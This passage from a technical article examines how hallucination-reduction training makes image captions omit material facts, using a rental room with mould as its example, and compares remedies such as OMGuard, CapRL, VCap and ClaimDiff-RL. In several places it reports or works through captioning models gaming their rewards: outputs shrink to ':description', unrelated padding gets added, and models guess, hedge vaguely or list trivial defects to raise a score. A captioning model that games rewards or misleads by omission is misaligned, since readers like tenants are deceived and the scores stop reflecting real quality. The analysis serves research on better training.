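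We do not know whether the same training would make a vision-language model omit mould, but it would probably depend on what the raters could see. Raters who saw only the caption might prefer the pleasant Caption A, while raters who also saw the photograph could rate it lower. Both kinds of training could lead a model to omit mould in a dark corner, because it is hard to identify with confidence and tenants would rather not hear about it.

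### Whether the lost details matter

Two tuned models, like Captions A and B, can have the same coverage but omit very different facts. Lee's results on COCO do not measure coverage of stains or mould. Suppose a set of photographs contains 90 ordinary details and 10 that are material to a tenant.

| Captions | Ordinary details mentioned | Material details mentioned | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
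| Tuned model 1 | 57 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 65% |
| Tuned model 2 | 63 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 65% |

Both tuned models lose 15 points of coverage. The first gives less detail but still gives tenants the same warnings, while the second omits most of them.

The position of the lost objects hints at which case is more likely. Lee divided the objects in each base caption into thirds by order of first mention. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR dropped 3% to 7% of the real objects from the first third, but 36% to 51% of those from the last third. If captions usually begin with the most prominent things, tuning mainly removes the less prominent ones, which would probably include a small patch of mould. Hallucinated objects also tend to come late, so a late mention of mould would be less reliable than an early mention of a sofa.

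Nguyen and colleagues say that their shorter captions, which average 81 tokens instead of 110, lose no essential information. They base this on reading examples and on standard measures, neither of which accounts for what a particular reader needed to know.

Lee's method could answer the question with better labels. People would mark the details in each photograph that matter to a stated reader, such as a tenant, before any model captioned it. Researchers would then compare the tuned model with the base model stopped at the same overall coverage. If the tuned model mentioned fewer of the marked details, its training would have disproportionately removed material facts. The scoring would also need to credit hedged descriptions such as "dark marks, possibly mould", or it would penalise appropriate uncertainty.

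## Methods that restore material facts without bland text

Training against hallucination can make captions mention less, so a remedy has to restore the facts that matter to the reader. The captions also should not be so general that they fit almost any image, or so long that the important facts get lost. Researchers have tried rewriting misleading text, rewarding captions for the questions they answer, rewarding precision and coverage together, and having a model describe an image before it reads the surrounding text. Of the methods described here, only OMGuard, the rewriting system, was designed to address misleading impressions and tested on them. Researchers tested the reward methods mainly on coverage and accuracy, and tested the method that describes the image first by counting wrong answers to questions.

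### Measuring blandness

"A room with furniture" is a true caption for the photograph of the rental room, but it would fit most rental rooms. One way to test for this blandness is to give a reader the caption and ten photographs of similar rooms, and ask which one it describes. If the caption fits *k* of the photographs equally well, the reader has a 1/*k* chance of choosing correctly. "A room with furniture" might fit all ten, for a 10% chance, while Caption A might fit only two, for a 50% chance.

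A caption can pass this test and still mislead. A reader of Caption A would easily pick out the room from nine others that had no sofa or plant. But if one of the other photographs showed the same room after repairs, without the stain or the mould, the reader would probably choose that one. Researchers could therefore use the test to detect material omissions by including pictures that differ from the original only in the material facts.

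A second approach is to count specific facts per word, as Huang and colleagues do with their density measure. This penalises padding, but it must be used with a measure of coverage.

A third approach is to ask which captions readers prefer. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used CapArena, a test that compares a model's captions with those of other models in 600 pairs. A vision-language model judged the pairs, so the scores are only indirect evidence of what people prefer. Human raters would need to see the photograph as well as the captions, and to know what the reader wants the caption for.

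### Why precision alone favours bland text

A general statement is at least as likely to be true as a more specific version of it. Suppose a model is 95% sure there is a mark on the ceiling, 80% sure the mark is a stain and 70% sure it is a water stain. If training rewards only precision, "mark" is the best of these words, and "a room" is safer still. Even if the caption still mentions the ceiling, it leaves out the detail that is useful to the tenant.

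A single score for overall quality can have a similar effect. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro rated captions from 0 to 10 and a captioning model trained on the ratings. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more facts. The model's F1 score for describing how many objects a picture contained also fell, from 44.1 to 37.0 when the judge had a reference caption and to 31.1 when the judge had only the picture.

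Judges can also reward captions for being short or long. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested two models as judges. One favoured short captions, and the captioning model's output eventually shrank to ":description". The other favoured long captions, and the captioning model learned to add long passages unrelated to the picture.

### Correcting headlines with OMGuard

Li and colleagues built OMGuard from Qwen3-VL-8B to detect and correct misleading news previews. Like the models that labelled the benchmark, it first writes what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the full article. It then explains any important difference between the two conclusions and classifies the preview as misleading or not. For misleading previews, it uses the explanation to rewrite the headline, adding at most three words and leaving the image unchanged.

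Each of the 5,000 training examples included both readings. The researchers trained the model to produce only the explanation and the verdict, because a preview allows many reasonable readings and a model trained to write them might only have learned to imitate a style.

The table compares OMGuard with other versions of the same model on the 1,000 test previews.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy | Recall on misleading previews | Recall on non-misleading previews |
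|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Trained to write the readings too | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| OMGuard | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Training on contrasted readings made OMGuard much better at catching misleading previews, but the model also wrongly flagged 16% of the previews that weren't misleading. If 5% of real previews were misleading, as in the earlier made-up example, OMGuard would catch 44 of the 50 misleading previews in every 1,000, six more than Qwen3-VL-235B. But it would also wrongly flag 152 others, about four times as many as Qwen3-VL-235B would. A newsroom checking its own headlines might accept that many false alarms, but a platform that puts public warnings on posts probably would not.

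Li and colleagues tested the rewriting on 265 misleading previews that GPT-5 had already corrected, both with minimal edits and with freer rewriting. A correction counts as successful if the process that originally labelled the preview misleading no longer does so. The table gives the success rates for freer rewriting.

| Model | Detects, explains and rewrites | Rewrites using the benchmark's explanation |
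|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27% | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56% | 90% |
| OMGuard | 75% | 95% |

OMGuard also corrected 75% of headlines when its instructions asked for minimal edits. The original 8-billion-parameter model could already rewrite most headlines successfully when told what was missing, but its success rate was 17% when told only that the headline was misleading. The main difficulty was therefore finding the omission. For the rental room, adding "mould, stained ceiling" to Caption A takes only three words, but the model first has to identify these as the missing facts.

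The 75% success rate overstates how many misleading previews OMGuard could repair because it leaves out 235 of the 500 in the test set, which were harder to correct. OMGuard repaired about 199 headlines, or 40% of the 500. Its "minimal" edits also kept much less of the original wording than GPT-5's did, scoring about 11 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases, compared with 46 for GPT-5. Some of OMGuard's success may therefore come from changing more than the instructions allowed. A model judged whether each rewrite worked, so the result is not direct evidence about what readers would believe.

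### When the image itself misleads

A better headline sometimes can't fix a misleading preview, because the image suggests a different kind of event, identity or time from the one in the article. Li and colleagues had a model sort misleading previews by whether a new headline should be enough. With free rewriting, GPT-5 corrected 88% of the previews classed as fixable through text, but only 46% of those classed as misleading mainly because of the image. Its overall rate was 78%, which implies that roughly a quarter of the previews were in the second group.

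In a small pilot, the researchers added generated images that better matched the articles to 20 previews that rewriting could not correct. This corrected 90% of the previews. The researchers did not check whether the generated images were factually accurate. They suggest that editors choose a more representative photograph from an archive rather than replace news photographs with generated ones. For the rental room, this would mean showing the whole photograph instead of a pleasant crop with a warning beneath it.

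### Rewarding captions for the questions they answer

Xing and colleagues replaced the judge's overall score with a test of how useful a caption is. The captioning model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, writes several captions of a picture. As in CapProbe, a text-only model answers multiple-choice questions from each caption, and the share it gets right is the caption's reward. The captioning model doesn't see the questions, so it can't tailor captions to them. The researchers kept only questions that another model answered correctly with the picture and incorrectly without it, to exclude those answerable by common sense.

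Across 11 benchmarks, the average share of questions that a text-only model could answer from the captions rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, the same as for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In a smaller experiment on five benchmarks, training with one question per picture raised the average from 40.6% to 48.0%, and three questions per picture raised it to 48.5%. A captioning model apparently needs few questions about each picture to learn which kinds of detail to include. The mix of questions therefore affects how much each kind of detail counts in training, and if few questions are about damp, the model gets little training to mention mould.

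The questions cover only part of a picture, so an invented detail elsewhere may go unpenalized. Tang and colleagues found that the trained model's correctness score on nine benchmarks was 66.9, slightly below the original model's 67.8. Long captions also have an advantage because they are more likely to contain the answers. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video and added a reward for conciseness. A caption gets full marks for length up to 2,048 tokens, and the marks then fall steadily to zero at 3,072. Even the lower limit is more than three times the average length of Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions in CapProbe, so the reward would do little to keep an ordinary image caption short.

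*Visionary-R1* (2025) uses a similar reward to improve reasoning about pictures. The model writes a caption before reasoning towards an answer, and training rewards the caption only if the model's language component can answer the question from the caption alone.

These rewards do not distinguish a misled reader from one who doesn't know. In CapRL, anything other than the correct answer scores 0. Caption A leads the tenant to answer that the room is dry, yet it scores the same on that question as "a room with a sofa", which leaves the tenant unsure. A reward that penalizes misleading impressions could give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "cannot tell" and −1 for a wrong answer, and the text-only model could be instructed to read the caption as a tenant would. With one question about the ceiling and one about the wall by the window, Caption A would score −2 and the vague caption 0.

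### Rewarding precision and coverage together

Tang and colleagues combine a question-answering reward for completeness with a reward for correctness. To measure correctness, they split a caption into separate claims and have a model check up to five against the picture. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and with both. The table shows the share of questions a model could answer from the captions, and a score for how well the captions' claims matched the pictures.

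| Training reward | Text in pictures: questions answered | Text in pictures: correctness | Charts: questions answered | Charts: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.2% | 82.3 | 71.0% | 64.5 |
| Completeness only | 47.9% | 81.9 | 74.6% | 65.8 |
| Correctness only | 40.5% | 83.6 | 71.6% | 68.1 |
| Both | 55.3% | 83.1 | 75.1% | 66.7 |

The correctness reward alone made captions much less useful for questions about text in pictures, but not for questions about charts, probably because each transcribed word could be wrong. Oddly, the completeness reward alone also lowered the share of questions answered about text in pictures, so differences of two or three points may be chance. The combined reward raised the average share of questions answered across nine benchmarks from 50.1% to 52.8%, while correctness rose only from 70.2 to 70.6.

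Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, compare each generated caption with a reference caption and use the picture to settle disagreements. A missing fact counts as an omission only if the picture supports it, so an error in the reference should not teach the model to hallucinate. They argue that even a short reference can push a model towards covering everything. Suppose a picture contains *N* facts, the caption covers *c* of them, and the reference lists *m* facts chosen at random. The chance that the caption covers every fact in the reference is:

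*c*/*N* × (*c* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*c* − *m* + 1)/(*N* − *m* + 1)

Captions A and B each cover six of the room's eight details. If the reference lists two of the eight at random, each caption has a 6/8 × 5/7 = 54% chance of covering both. A caption with seven details has a 75% chance, so adding any missing detail improves the odds. But if reference captions nearly always mention the sofa and the window and almost never the mould, Caption A will nearly always pass, and training will do little to restore the mould.

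On a benchmark of detailed captions, the method raised the precision of Qwen3-VL-8B from 82.7% to 86.4% and its coverage from 55.6% to 60.9%. These figures come from a second round of training, which used reference captions written by the model from the first round. When Lu and colleagues repeated the first round without the completeness score, precision was 87.9% and coverage was 55.3%. Leaving out completeness therefore kept coverage from improving but didn't cause a large drop.

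The improvement came with very long captions. The table shows errors that human annotators confirmed in captions of 500 images.

| Model | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed false statements | Average words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCap | 4,137 | 494 | 1,511 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 4,289 | 442 | 497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6,964 | 576 | 446 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7,997 | 996 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9,749 | 593 | 351 |

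VCap had the fewest omissions, but Seed 2.0 Pro had only 4% more with a third of the words. The comparison also favours long captions, because the researchers looked for omissions by comparing the five models' captions with one another. Every extra detail in VCap's captions could count as an omission in the other four. A caption of 1,511 words would take about ten minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute, and a blind tenant might stop listening before hearing about the mould.

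### Choosing how much omissions should cost

*ClaimDiff-RL* makes the balance between false statements and omissions easier to adjust. A judge lists the differences between a generated caption and a reference, checks each one against the image and assigns every error one of three severity levels. The researchers varied the weight of each level and measured the results on 160 images.

| Weights, from least to most severe | False statements per caption | Missing facts per caption |
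|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier penalties for severe errors reduced false statements but increased omissions, so the judge probably rated false statements as more severe. A severity scale for tenants could rate omitting mould as one of the most severe errors, though nobody appears to have tried this.

The judge also reported fewer omissions without the human reference caption, averaging 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of 0.80 for the same captions. Agreement between two judges was weaker for missing facts than for false statements. A checklist of facts that matter to tenants might therefore be more reliable than asking a judge whether anything important is missing.

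The method penalises vague language, which could discourage honest warnings. A program counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", and allows one for every 90 words. Each one above that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 20-word caption is too short to be allowed any, so one that included "dark marks by the window, possibly mould" would lose nearly 10% of its reward, even if the photograph were too blurred to justify a firmer claim.

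### Describing the image before reading the context

Text accompanying an image can change what a model reports seeing in it. Lai and Huang (2026) call this contextual sycophancy in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*. They tested six models on 499 images that conflict with common sense, pairing each image with a false sentence that supports the common-sense expectation.

Lai and Huang's remedy has two steps. The model first describes the image, given the question but not the accompanying text. Then, in a separate call, it receives the description, the question and the text, and gives a final answer. They instruct the model to trust a confident description over text that contradicts it. For comparison, they also ran both steps with the text included from the start. The table shows how accurately the models answered.

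| Model | One step, image and text together | Two steps, text present from the start | Two steps, text withheld at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

For GPT-5.1, splitting the task into two steps helped more than withholding the text. Withholding the text made Kimi-K2.5 less accurate, and Qwen3-VL Instruct did best in a single step. The very low 7.9% figure also depends on how the false text was worded. When GPT-4o wrote new false text for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68% in one step and 85% in two.

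Lai and Huang tested false text and wrong answers, not misleading captions, but the method could be adapted for the rental room. The model could describe the photograph before reading the landlord's advertisement, which might say "freshly decorated and dry throughout". It should still be told that the description is for a prospective tenant, because otherwise it might list the furniture and overlook the mould.

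Withholding context can also make a caption blander. Without the article, a model might describe a news photograph only as "soldiers in a square". The model therefore needs the context at the second step, but it could then again leave out something unwelcome. Keeping the first description would help, because a program could flag any material fact in that description that is missing from the final caption.

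### A worked reward for the rental room

Several of these ideas can be combined in a simple reward:

Reward = weighted coverage − 2 × hallucination rate − 0.01 × number of words

The table uses the tenant's weights from earlier, 5 for each defect and 1 for each other detail. The hallucination rate, the share of a caption's claims that are false, is 0 for every caption in the table.

| Caption | Weighted coverage | Words | Reward |
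|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 6/16 = 0.375 | 20 | 0.175 |
| Caption B | 14/16 = 0.875 | 20 | 0.675 |
| "This photograph shows a room" | 0 | 5 | −0.05 |
| All eight details, named plainly | 16/16 = 1 | 20 | 0.80 |
| All eight, with "some discolouration to ceiling and window surround" | 16/16 = 1 | 19 | 0.81 |

A reward for precision alone would give all five captions the same score. This reward scores Caption B well above Caption A and the bland caption lowest. But it scores "some discolouration" slightly higher than a plain mention of the stain and the mould, because the vague wording is one word shorter. If the scoring program doesn't count the vague phrase as a match, that caption's score drops to 0.185.

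A model could also exploit the reward by guessing. Suppose it has written six true claims and might add "mould by window". If the mould is real, coverage rises by 5/16. If not, one of the seven claims is false, which lowers the reward by 2/7. The three extra words lower it by 0.03 either way. Guessing therefore raises the reward on average when the model's confidence is above about 53%, compared with 91% for an ordinary detail with a weight of 1. Mentioning mould at 53% confidence may be right, but the reward does not encourage adding "possibly" and deducts for the extra word.

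A model can also exploit the reward by listing defects that nobody asked about. If training uses the tenant's weights for every photograph, the model may learn to mention a stained ceiling in the caption for a photograph of a birthday party. Even when the reader is a tenant, the reward can favour the wrong defects. Suppose the room also has a scuffed skirting board, a dusty lampshade, a scratched floor and a faded curtain, and the scoring program gives each of these defects a weight of 5, raising the total weight to 36. A 20-word caption that lists only these four defects scores 20/36 − 0.2 = 0.36, while Caption B scores 14/36 − 0.2 = 0.19.

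The caption that lists minor flaws might mislead the tenant even more than Caption A, because the tenant would assume that a writer who mentioned a dusty lampshade would also have mentioned mould. Weighting each fact by how much it changes tenants' decisions would remove most of the incentive to write such a caption, since few people would turn down a room because of a lampshade.
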